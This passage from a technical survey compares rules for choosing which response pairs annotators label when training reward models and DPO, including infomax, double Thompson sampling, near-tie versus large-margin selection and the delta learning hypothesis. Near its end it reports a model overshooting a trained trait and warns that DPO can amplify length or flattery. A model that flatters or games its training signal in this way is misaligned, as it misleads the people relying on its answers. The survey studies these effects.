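| A against D | 95% | 90% | 91% | 0.001 |
| B against D | 94% | 97% | 90% | 0.001 |
| C against D | 82% | 83% | 96% | 0.006 |

Infomax picks B and C, because heads 1 and 2 give B a fairly high probability of being better than C and head 3 gives it a fairly low one. Double Thompson sampling depends only on which response each head scores highest. This is A for head 1, B for head 2 and C for head 3, so the method picks two of these three, with each pair equally likely. D could be picked only through the random fallback in step 4, which would almost never happen here with $K = 30$.

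| Rule | A and B | A and C | B and C | Any pair with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 46% | 19% | 29% | 7% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.1 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Infomax | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Double Thompson sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The Boltzmann rows score each response by the average of the three heads, and the passive row treats the four responses as equally likely. At a low temperature, Boltzmann sampling rarely picks C, because its average score is only 1.1, even though head 3 gives it the highest score of the four. The developer therefore probably won't find out if head 3 is right.

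A fifth response, E, shows how infomax and double Thompson sampling can choose different pairs. Suppose the heads score E at −3.5, 1.0 and −3.5. No head scores it highest, and two score it lowest. But head 2 gives E a 90% chance of beating D, while the others give it 6–8%. The variance of these probabilities is 0.23, more than twice the variance for B and C. Infomax would now choose D and E for labeling, though both are poor responses. Double Thompson sampling would still choose among A, B and C.

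### The first large result

Dwaracherla and colleagues described their results as the first to show substantial benefits from active exploration in tuning large language models. They took their prompts from Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness. Each round used 32 prompts, with 100 candidate responses per prompt from Gemini Nano, which stayed fixed throughout.

To evaluate a reward model, the researchers used Gemini Nano to generate 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then kept the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. They used this method, called best-of-100 sampling, as a substitute for reinforcement learning because it takes less compute. The simulator then estimated the probability that each selected response would be preferred to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate was the average of these probabilities.

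Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates over five random seeds. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. The researchers attribute this to Infomax seeking information even when it doesn't help find good responses. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000.

Boltzmann sampling was the best of the rules that used a single head. The researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 1,000 and got the best results from low ones, so it helps to ask about the responses that currently look best. Double Thompson sampling brought a further large gain, but it used an ensemble instead of a single head as well as a different rule. Comparing it with infomax better isolates the effect of the rule, because both used an ensemble of the same design.

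The researchers followed one prompt through training to show what uncertainty contributes. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but both reward models sometimes predicted the opposite. Under double Thompson sampling, the range of plausible predictions always extended above 50%, and the model eventually ordered the responses correctly. Under Boltzmann sampling, the model still had the order wrong after 40,000 labels. Such errors persist at a low temperature because a good response with a low score rarely appears in another query. Since the researchers chose this one prompt, the example doesn't show how often this mechanism matters.

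The tenfold figure depends on a simulator that both provided the labels and evaluated the results. The simulator was built on the larger Gemini Pro and agreed with about 75% of the human choices in held-out data, so a reward model trained under any of the rules compared could score well by learning preferences that people don't share.

Training the reward models only on the latest 3,200 labels may have favoured double Thompson sampling. The double Thompson model had about 3,000 labels, so it could still train on all of them. The passive model had 30,000, and almost nine-tenths of them were no longer used for training, although they had influenced its weights earlier. A passive model that kept training on all its labels might have needed fewer.

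### The 2026 study

Asghari and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers from the 2024 study, later trained the language model as well as the reward model. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on example responses but not on preferences. They took 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulator was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

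Infomax picked two of the 16 responses that the current language model wrote to each prompt. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting model matched the win rate of a conventional model trained on 200,000. Both win rates are against the original Gemma model, with the simulator as judge.

In one of the paper's examples of what infomax selects, the prompt asks whether a passage about drinking water expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the smallest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." An annotator answers the question by choosing between the first two, but a choice between the last two shows at most a preference in wording.

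These examples come from a reward model that had not yet seen any labels. Its heads had random weights, so their disagreement could reflect only how differently the language model represented the two responses. Infomax therefore mostly selects dissimilar responses at first, and only later selects pairs whose ranking the labels have left uncertain. This may help explain its strong early results in 2024.

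### What the tenfold gain includes

The conventional model differs from the best one in more than the choice of pairs. The study compares four variants:

| Variant | Model that writes the responses | How the queried pair is chosen | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | at random | once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | a model renewed every 25,600 labels | at random | from scratch every 25,600 labels |
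| Online | the current model | at random from 16 responses | after every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | the current model | by infomax from 16 responses | after every 64 labels |

The tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, so it combines the benefits of fresh responses, frequent updates and selection. We can't learn much from periodic training at that point, because its first renewal comes only after 25,600 labels.

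The online variants also use a modified training rule. The reward model estimates the probability $p$ that response $y$ beats response $y'$, and training makes $y$ more or less likely in proportion to

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each response's training signal. Without it, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.2, and the other response gets −0.2 when the rule is applied to the pair in reverse order. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01, the signals would be +0.21 and −0.19, so on balance training would slightly favour responses that the model already produces.

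Without this small nudge, the model's win rate collapsed after some number of batches. Going back to an earlier version of the model or lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

The online variants also get more training out of each label. After a batch of 64, the language model learns from the labelled pairs and from pairs of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then learns from pairs chosen by the reward model's scores alone, using 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. The offline variant trains the language model on random pairs.

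Comparing the online and uncertainty-guided variants largely isolates the effect of selection. Apart from how they choose pairs, they differ mainly in the reward model's head, which is linear in the online variant and has two hidden layers in the uncertainty-guided one. The researchers report that the larger head didn't help the other variants. The uncertainty-guided variant had the higher win rate. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, likewise observes that periodic and online training help but do not match the uncertainty-guided variant. The paper plots these win rates but doesn't state how many labels the online variant would need to catch up, so it gives no figure for the labels saved by selection alone.

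*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such a figure. It compares active selection with passive sampling on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model updated continually in both cases. The active method needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as the passive one. But it also trained the language model on extra comparisons that the ensemble had labelled, so the gain isn't purely due to selection. The two studies' tasks and models differ too much for us to divide one gain by the other, but both studies suggest that selection accounts for only part of the tenfold figure.

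Other researchers would find it hard to check the 2026 result directly. The prompts are internal to Google and, according to the paper, its description isn't meant to be detailed enough to reproduce the work.

### The projection to a thousandfold

The paper also predicts that the uncertainty-guided method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. Nobody has run either experiment. The prediction comes from fitting this curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, separately for each method:

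$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, where the trained and original models are equally good. The constant $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times as many labels would halve those losses.

Write $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the uncertainty-guided method and $a_0$ and $b_0$ for offline training. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels, $m$, that would match $n$ selected ones:

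$$m = a_0\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}$$

The saving grows with $n$ whenever $b_1$ is larger than $b_0$. The paper doesn't state the fitted constants, but we can estimate their ratio from the reported savings. If 20,000 selected labels match 200,000 offline labels, and a million selected labels match a billion offline labels, then a 50-fold increase in selected labels matches a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels. This requires $b_1/b_0$ to be about 2.2. If the ratio were 2.0, the saving at a million labels would be 500-fold rather than 1,000-fold, so a small error in the fit has a large effect on the prediction.

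The curve is also assumed to rise towards a win rate of 100% for both methods, however slowly. The win rates in the 2024 study all appeared to level off, which its authors expected for any reward model of fixed size. If offline training levelled off below the other method's win rate, no number of offline labels would match it, and the saving would have no finite value. The tenfold saving was measured in one simulated setting, but the thousandfold saving requires extending the offline curve from about 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many as the data cover.

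### Why infomax lost in 2024 and came back in 2026

The 2026 study uses the rule that had performed far worse in 2024. Asghari and colleagues say they want pairs for which the annotator's choice will be informative, but they don't report a run with double Thompson sampling or explain why they changed rules.

One likely reason is that the candidates came from a fixed model in the first study and from an improving one in the second. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither paper tests it. Gemini Nano wrote poor responses as often at the end of the 2024 experiment as at the beginning, so Infomax could keep using labels on them, as with D and E above, even though the evaluation depended only on finding the best of 100 responses. In 2026, training made poor responses less common. If most of the 16 candidates are responses the model might reasonably give, information about almost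 any pair is useful.

Other differences may have had the same effect. In 2026, infomax chose from 16 responses to a prompt instead of 100, so it had far fewer chances to find an odd pair with an extreme variance. The language model learned from both the lowest-scored and highest-scored responses, so the reward model's accuracy mattered for both. The reward model was also larger, with 100 ensemble members instead of ten, and its underlying language model also adapted to the labels.

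Liu, Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from outside Google. They argue that the right rule depends on who gives the labels. If an application collects comparisons from its own users, both responses in every query should be good, because people are relying on them. If a developer pays annotators, poor responses do no harm, and only the quality of the final model matters. Double Thompson sampling was designed for the first situation. In the second, it may keep querying responses confidently rated as good and neglect others that could turn out better. The 2024 study used double Thompson sampling but measured success by the final reward model, which Liu, Chen and colleagues consider a mismatch.

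They compared three rules on a language model that they updated continually. The first was double Thompson sampling. The second picked the pair with the most uncertain difference in score, much as infomax does. The third was a hybrid that picked one response by Thompson sampling, then added the response whose comparison with the first was most uncertain. In the four-response example, the hybrid would pick B and C two-thirds of the time and A and C otherwise. The labels came from a reward model that always preferred the response with the higher score.

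Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, and the uncertainty rule gave the worst. The hybrid produced the best trained model, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling.

This fits the idea that choosing by uncertainty works better when the language model is improving, but Liu, Chen and colleagues also offer another explanation. They trained the language model directly on the selected pairs with DPO and similar methods, which learn little from two responses of similarly high quality. Pairs worth labeling for a reward model can therefore be poor training data for DPO. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to run infomax and double Thompson sampling with both a fixed and an improving model, and train the language model the same way each time.

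The uncertainty rule in that comparison differs slightly from infomax because it uses the variance of the difference in scores, while infomax uses the variance of the predicted probability. Both rules pick B and C in the example, but they rank other pairs differently. The difference in scores between C and D has a variance of 0.91 across the heads, compared with 0.61 for A and B, so the uncertainty rule ranks C and D higher. But all three heads give C at least an 82% chance of beating D, and differ mainly in how much better they rate it. Infomax gives such differences less weight, so its variance for A and B is five times its variance for C and D.

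### Later use of the hybrid rule

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) adopted the hybrid for a system that mainly decides which prompts need an annotator. It added a filter that excludes pairs if the heads' average prediction is close to an even split. A and B would fail this test, while A and C would narrowly pass. Removing the filter made only a small difference to the results. *AERO* didn't test the hybrid against infomax or double Thompson sampling, so the evidence for its advantage over those rules still comes from the 2024 comparison.

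Their experiments do allow a check on the method of Liu, Chen and colleagues with a judge that played no part in the labelling. They ran it alongside passive online DPO on three small models, then used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed reference model. These are the final win rates, corrected for judges' preference for long responses:

| Starting model | Passive online DPO | Method of Liu, Chen and colleagues |
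|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% with 64,000 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 labels |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% with 64,000 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 labels |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40.5% with 38,400 labels | 44.4% with 27,300 labels |

The active method beat the passive one by 1 to 4 percentage points in every comparison, with about 30% fewer labels. The scores come from a judge that neither method was optimized for. However, the passive results and the active result for the largest model each come from a single run, and the active method again used additional labels from its own ensemble.

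## Near ties or confident predictions: choosing by the predicted margin

Infomax and double Thompson sampling both need several plausible scores for every response. A developer who trains with DPO usually has one model, whose implicit rewards give each pair of responses a single predicted margin. The simplest selection rules rank pairs by that margin, but researchers have disagreed about whether to label the pairs with the smallest margins or the largest. In the example with four responses, a near-tie rule would pick A and B, which have the smallest margin (0.3), while a large-margin rule would pick B and D, which have the largest (2.8).

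### The case for near ties

Let $m$ be the predicted margin and $p = \sigma(m)$ the predicted probability that the response with the higher score wins. Count the label as 1 if that response wins and 0 if it loses. The average label is then $p$, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance $p(1-p)$ has slope $1-2p$, so it peaks at $p = 1/2$, where the margin is zero. Labels on near ties are the hardest to predict, so the model should have the most to learn from them. Lewis and Gale's program for sorting news articles worked on the same principle.

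The expression $p(1-p)$ is also the Fisher information in the label, a measure of how precisely one label determines the margin. It is 0.24 for A and B and 0.05 for B and D. If the model's probabilities were right, one label on A and B would narrow down their margin as much as four or five labels on B and D would narrow down theirs.

However, near ties may also have the noisiest labels. Suppose annotators prefer B to A 57% of the time, as the mean scores imply. A developer would need about 170 labels on that pair to be reasonably sure that B is better, and mistaking A for the better response would matter little because the two are almost equally good.

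Near ties can also be hard to train on. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that difficult pairs can destabilize training with losses such as DPO's, but still contain information useful for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The paper's method, MixDPO, uses a preference loss for the easy pairs and supervised fine-tuning for the hard ones. It did better than ordinary DPO on three benchmarks that use judge models.

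### The case for confident predictions

The argument for large margins comes from the way DPO adjusts a model. Write $z$ for the implicit reward of the winning response minus that of the losing one. The loss for one query is $-\log \sigma(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model's probabilities don't change during training, so the gradient with respect to the language model's parameters is

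$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, called the gradient weight, controls how strongly the query affects the model.

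Suppose the implicit rewards of B and D differ by 2.8 in favour of B. The weight is 0.94 if the annotator prefers D but only 0.06 if the annotator prefers B, in which case the developer has paid for a label that barely changes the model. For A and B, with a margin of 0.3, the weight is 0.57 or 0.43, so the query has a moderate effect either way.

Nobody knows before labelling which confident predictions are wrong. Let $q$ be the share of such pairs in which the annotator agrees with the model. The average gradient weight is

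$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

For an exact tie, $p$ is one half and the average weight is also one half, whatever the annotator thinks. For a confident prediction, the average weight is above one half only if $q$ is below one half, so large margins produce a larger average weight than ties only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more often than right.

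But conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel, so average weight isn't quite the right measure. Wins by the model's higher-scored response increase the margin with a total weight of $q(1-p)$, and its losses reduce the margin with a total weight of $(1-q)p$. The difference is $q-p$, the gap between the annotator's probability and the model's.

| Type of pair | Model's probability | Annotator's probability | Average weight | Weight after cancellation |
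|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tie | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Apparent tie that the model hasn't learned to judge | 50% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Confident and accurate prediction | 94% | 94% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Overconfident prediction | 94% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Selecting pairs with nearly tied predictions works if most of the ties reflect gaps in what the model has learned, while selecting pairs with large predicted margins works if the model is badly overconfident. It isn't possible to tell which condition holds from the predicted margin alone.

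### What happens if the labels are already known

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used the same gradient to argue for near ties. They assumed the model orders most pairs correctly, so $z$ is rarely negative and the gradient weight is greatest at $z = 0$. They computed $z$ for every pair in a labelled dataset and kept the 10% with the lowest values. On four datasets, DPO with these pairs gave win rates about 1 percentage point higher than DPO with a random 10%, as judged by GPT-4o.

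But the most negative values of $z$ are the lowest, and they belong to the pairs that the model orders wrongly with the greatest confidence. If the model gets more than a tenth of a dataset wrong, the selection contains no correctly ordered pairs. The result is therefore better evidence for training on confident mistakes than for training on near ties. This selection also saves no labels, since computing $z$ requires knowing which response won.

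When a language model confidently disagrees with a preference label, the label may be wrong. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model favoured the right answer by 5.5. A rule that selects pairs on which the two models disagree would give this pair a very high priority and train the language model on the error. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with the labels less often on pairs selected for such disagreement than on pairs where the reward model's scores differed clearly and the language model's did not.

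Implicit margins often contradict those of a separate reward model. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two, and some pairs with high implicit margins were ones that the reward model ordered strongly the other way. The implicit margins of two Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other, however, so a developer might be able to use a small model to estimate a larger one's margins, including the mistaken ones.

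### The 2024 experiment that favoured large margins

Muldrew and colleagues tested the large-margin rule, which they call preference certainty, on unlabelled candidate pairs. In one task, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters had to continue a film review positively from its first few words. In the other, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts. In each round, GPT-4 labelled 128 pairs and the researchers retrained from the original model.

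They compared certainty with random choice and with a rule based on entropy, which they estimated from $N = 8$ responses to each prompt:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

Entropy doesn't depend on which response an annotator would prefer. A fourth rule combined entropy with the predicted margin, using entropy to shortlist prompts. For the summaries, ranking 8,192 posts by entropy to select 128 queries required about 65,000 responses.

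GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 new prompts. It compared the trained model's film reviews with the original model's, and its summaries with ones written by people. These are the average win rates over nine random seeds, with standard errors of at most 1.7 percentage points:

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Entropy and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
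| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, choosing by certainty had its largest lead over random choice at 256 labels, with a win rate of 82% against 76%. On summaries, its lead reached 4 points at 512 labels. Choosing by certainty modestly reduced the number of labels needed on film reviews, where 512 labels did almost as well as 768 chosen at random. On summaries, 256 labels chosen by certainty matched 512 chosen at random, but random choice improved so slowly with more labels that a small error in either win rate would change this comparison a lot.

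Entropy alone did little better than random choice. Combining it with certainty helped a little on the larger sets of film reviews but not consistently on summaries, so the researchers recommended certainty alone.

To see why certainty worked, they plotted histograms of the probability that the model had given to GPT-4's preferred response in each selected pair. Random choice spread the pairs fairly evenly, while certainty selected many confident mistakes. The researchers attribute certainty's better results to these mistakes. They don't state what share of the confident predictions were wrong, so we can't tell from the histograms whether it was more than half, as the average-weight argument requires.

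### The 2024 experiment that favoured near ties

A few months later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The trained model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and PairRM, a public reward model, provided the labels.

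To select pairs within a prompt, the researchers chose the pair with the smallest or largest margin among the 28 possible pairs, or took the first two responses as a random baseline. To select prompts across the corpus, they formed one random pair per prompt and kept the prompts whose pairs had the smallest or largest margins. They then trained the model further with DPO and compared its responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, using both PairRM and GPT-4 as judges.

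In both places, choosing the smallest margins gave better results than random choice, which beat choosing the largest margins. In the corpus experiment, expanding the large-margin selection from 15,000 pairs to all 20,000 added the nearest ties, and the win rate rose clearly. Expanding the near-tie selection in the same way added the pairs with the largest margins, and the win rate fell. The labels on confident predictions seem to have done harm as well as wasted money. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to them.

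The researchers also checked how often the model's predictions agreed with the labels:

| Selection | Smallest margins | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Within a prompt | 55% correct | 63% correct |
| Across the corpus | 54% correct | 61% correct |

The model was only slightly better than chance on near ties, as expected, but it was also wrong on well over a third of its most confident predictions.

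Yang and colleagues give a second reason to prefer small margins. An implicit margin measures how much training has changed the relative probability of two responses. If it is close to zero, the model still treats the pair much as the reference model did, so it may have learned little about that kind of pair. The researchers found that larger margins roughly went with larger differences between the two models' probabilities, and they take this as partial support for their reasoning.

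An implicit reward is the sum of contributions from every token (a short piece of text that a model processes), so long responses could have large margins because of their length. Dividing each reward by the response's length changed the corpus ranking considerably but didn't improve the results. In direct comparisons, models trained on near ties chosen with this correction won 48% of the time when selection was within prompts and 49% when it was across the corpus.

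In another experiment, the model went through three rounds with 10,000 prompts each. The researchers chose the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, then labelled the half of these pairs with the smallest margins. Performance improved in every round, whereas with random pairs it improved for one or two rounds and then declined.

They also varied the number of prompts per round, with a total of 30,000:

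| Prompts in the three rounds | Win rate according to PairRM | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |

Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the labelling budget early, because a better model then writes the responses for later rounds. The two judges disagree on whether this is better than an even split, and the researchers give no margins of error. Both judges gave the lowest win rate to the schedule that left most of the labelling until last.

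Near ties may look better in this experiment than they would if people labeled the pairs. The researchers treated every label as equally expensive, although they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to judge than others. A reward model also takes no longer to judge a near tie than an obvious choice.

### Explaining the conflict

Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the models' starting points. Muldrew and colleagues started with models that had no preference training and used very few labels, so pairs with large gradients could change those models substantially. Llama-3-8B had already gone through a round of DPO.

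This explanation is unconvincing because that round did not eliminate most confident mistakes. The model was still wrong on 37–39% of the pairs with the largest margins, and those mistakes should have produced especially strong gradients. Labelling errors are also unlikely to explain the poor results, because the large-margin rule did badly even when PairRM both labelled the training pairs and judged the resulting models.

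The average-weight formula explains Yang and colleagues' result better. If the model gives its preferred response a 94% chance of winning and is right 62% of the time, the average weight is 0.39, compared with 0.50 for a tie. But the formula makes Muldrew and colleagues' result harder to explain. After 128 labels, their film-review model beat the original 68% of the time, so its implicit rewards had probably become right more often than wrong. Its confident mistakes would then have had large gradients, but the selected batch would not have had a larger average weight than random pairs.

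Overconfidence could fill this gap. Muldrew and colleagues made 50 passes over their few hundred labels for film reviews and 70 for summaries, while Yang and colleagues made one pass over theirs. Repeated training on a small dataset can make a model much more confident than accurate, which increases the weight that remains after cancellation. However, Muldrew and colleagues also repeated the film-review experiment while keeping the updated model and taking only one gradient step on each new batch. Choosing by certainty still beat random choice over three seeds, so at least on that task, the advantage didn't depend on retraining from scratch or on repeated passes.

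It is also unclear whether the advantage fades as training continues. Certainty's lead on film reviews shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768, but by then random choice had a win rate of 88%, which left little room for improvement. On summaries, the lead grew from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 points at 512.

Two other results suggest that previous DPO training isn't the deciding factor. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from the combined entropy and certainty rule on newer models that hadn't yet had DPO. Huang and colleagues also selected pairs before DPO, and got better results from small implicit margins than from random choice. Their evidence is less direct because DPO margins are all zero at that stage, so they used the average log probability per token as the implicit reward. Their near ties therefore aren't the same pairs that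 a DPO margin would identify.

The tasks may matter more. Film reviews have one main criterion, positive sentiment, and pairs with a large margin there might differ obviously in quality, which could make them useful for DPO even if the model had already ordered them correctly. UltraFeedback, by contrast, covers many kinds of request. To test these explanations, researchers would need to run both rules from the same starting model and record the error rate of the selected predictions in every round. Neither 2024 paper reports how that rate changes during training.

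### Near ties that are still uncertain

A more recent proposal uses both the predicted margin and its uncertainty. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a reward model with a linear head on fixed features. They aim to identify the better response in every pair in the candidate pool with as few labels as possible. Each pair has an estimated margin and a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the estimate already identifies the better response with high confidence, so the pair needs no further label even if the interval is wide.

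Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |z^\top \hat\theta|$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $\hat\theta$ contains the head's estimated weights, $|z^\top \hat\theta|$ is the predicted margin, and $D(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval. The result is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.

The rule can be illustrated with the four responses by taking twice the standard deviation of the three heads' differences in score as a rough substitute for $D(z)$:

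| Pair | Predicted margin | Half-width | Half-width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| B and D | 2.8 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| C and D | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

The rule picks B and C. Their margin is larger than that of A and B, but much less certain. The three pairs with D have negative values and don't need labels.

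Zhao and Jun prove how many labels this can save in a simple case. Suppose there are $d$ pairs whose features have nothing in common, so that a label on one pair gives no information about the others. One pair has a small true margin $\epsilon$, and the rest have a true margin of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule that uses only the width of the intervals needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

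About half of the 200 would go to the single near tie, on which annotators split 52.5 to 47.5. This is because the goal is to order every pair correctly, so a mistake on a near tie counts as much as one on an obvious choice. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than pick the best response. A developer who only wanted good responses might prefer to leave a near tie unresolved.

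Their general guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm. It collects some initial labels, then works in rounds. In each round, it calculates how to distribute labels over the pool, collects them, and removes the pairs whose order has become clear. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}, \qquad H_\lambda = \sum_{z}\lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top$$

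Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels given to pair $z$, and $p_z$ is the true probability that its first response wins. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's margin remains under a given distribution of labels. Dividing by the squared true margin makes near ties count for more. $\rho^*$ is the resulting ratio for the worst pair under the best possible distribution.

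Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any method with the same reliability needs. If no true margin is larger than $M$, then $\rho^*$ is at most $1/(8\sigma(M)(1-\sigma(M)))$ times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. This factor is about 1.2 for $M=2$, 2.8 for $M=3$ and 19 for $M=5$. The algorithm's main term is therefore close to the best possible if preferences are moderate, but the guarantee weakens quickly when some are very strong.

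The guarantee requires that the true scores are linear in the features, that no pair is exactly tied, and that the developer knows a bound on how extreme the preferences are. The algorithm's confidence intervals are valid only for queries chosen without looking at the labels, so at the end it has to repeat all the queries from its main rounds, which roughly doubles the number of queries.

The practical rule avoids these complications, and Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a frozen Gemma 2 model with a linear head, revealed the labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with any of the five alternatives. The pure near-tie rule started slowly but eventually almost caught up. D-optimal design, which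 spreads labels over the features without considering whether a pair's order is already clear, started well but then levelled off.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, which had played no part in the labelling, scored the responses chosen with their method higher, on average, than those chosen with any alternative. The advantage over D-optimal design was fairly small, and some of the confidence intervals for the comparisons included zero. None of the alternatives was a large-margin rule, so the experiment doesn't directly test Muldrew and colleagues' proposal.

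In a synthetic experiment with a practical version of the more complicated algorithm, a pure near-tie rule did much worse than random choice. The pool had 60 pairs with large margins and 40 with small ones, and all the small-margin pairs differed in essentially the same way. The near-tie rule used most of its labels on those 40 pairs, which provided little information about the other features. Even after 20,000 labels, many of the large-margin pairs still had intervals that included zero. The experiment measured success by the share of pairs whose intervals excluded zero, which is what Zhao and Jun's algorithm is designed to achieve, so the size of its lead may not carry over to prediction accuracy.

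## Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality

The large-margin rule that Muldrew and colleagues tested relied on the language model's own implicit rewards. Yang and colleagues later found that such rewards mispredicted the better response in well over a third of the pairs with the largest margins. A developer with a more accurate model of quality can aim for pairs in which the annotator will consider one response much better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for doing this, which is that a language model can learn from such a pair even if it already writes better responses than both.

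### The delta learning hypothesis

Supervised fine-tuning helps only if the response to be imitated is better than what the model already writes. Preference training also gives the model a worse response to move away from. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta, and propose that it teaches the model more than the quality of the better response does. Write $\mu(x,y)$ for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Their hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

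1. The better response, $y_w$, is no better than the model's own, so imitating it harms the model or at best does nothing.
2. Preference training on the pair makes the model's responses better than $y_w$.

They first tested this with a quality that they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either to imitate responses or, with DPO, to prefer one response to another:

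| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |
| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

Neither response in the successful pairs had as many headings as the model normally wrote, yet training on them increased the number more than tenfold. The model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests a risk that DPO could exaggerate length or flattery if the better responses in a dataset are slightly longer or more flattering as well as more accurate.

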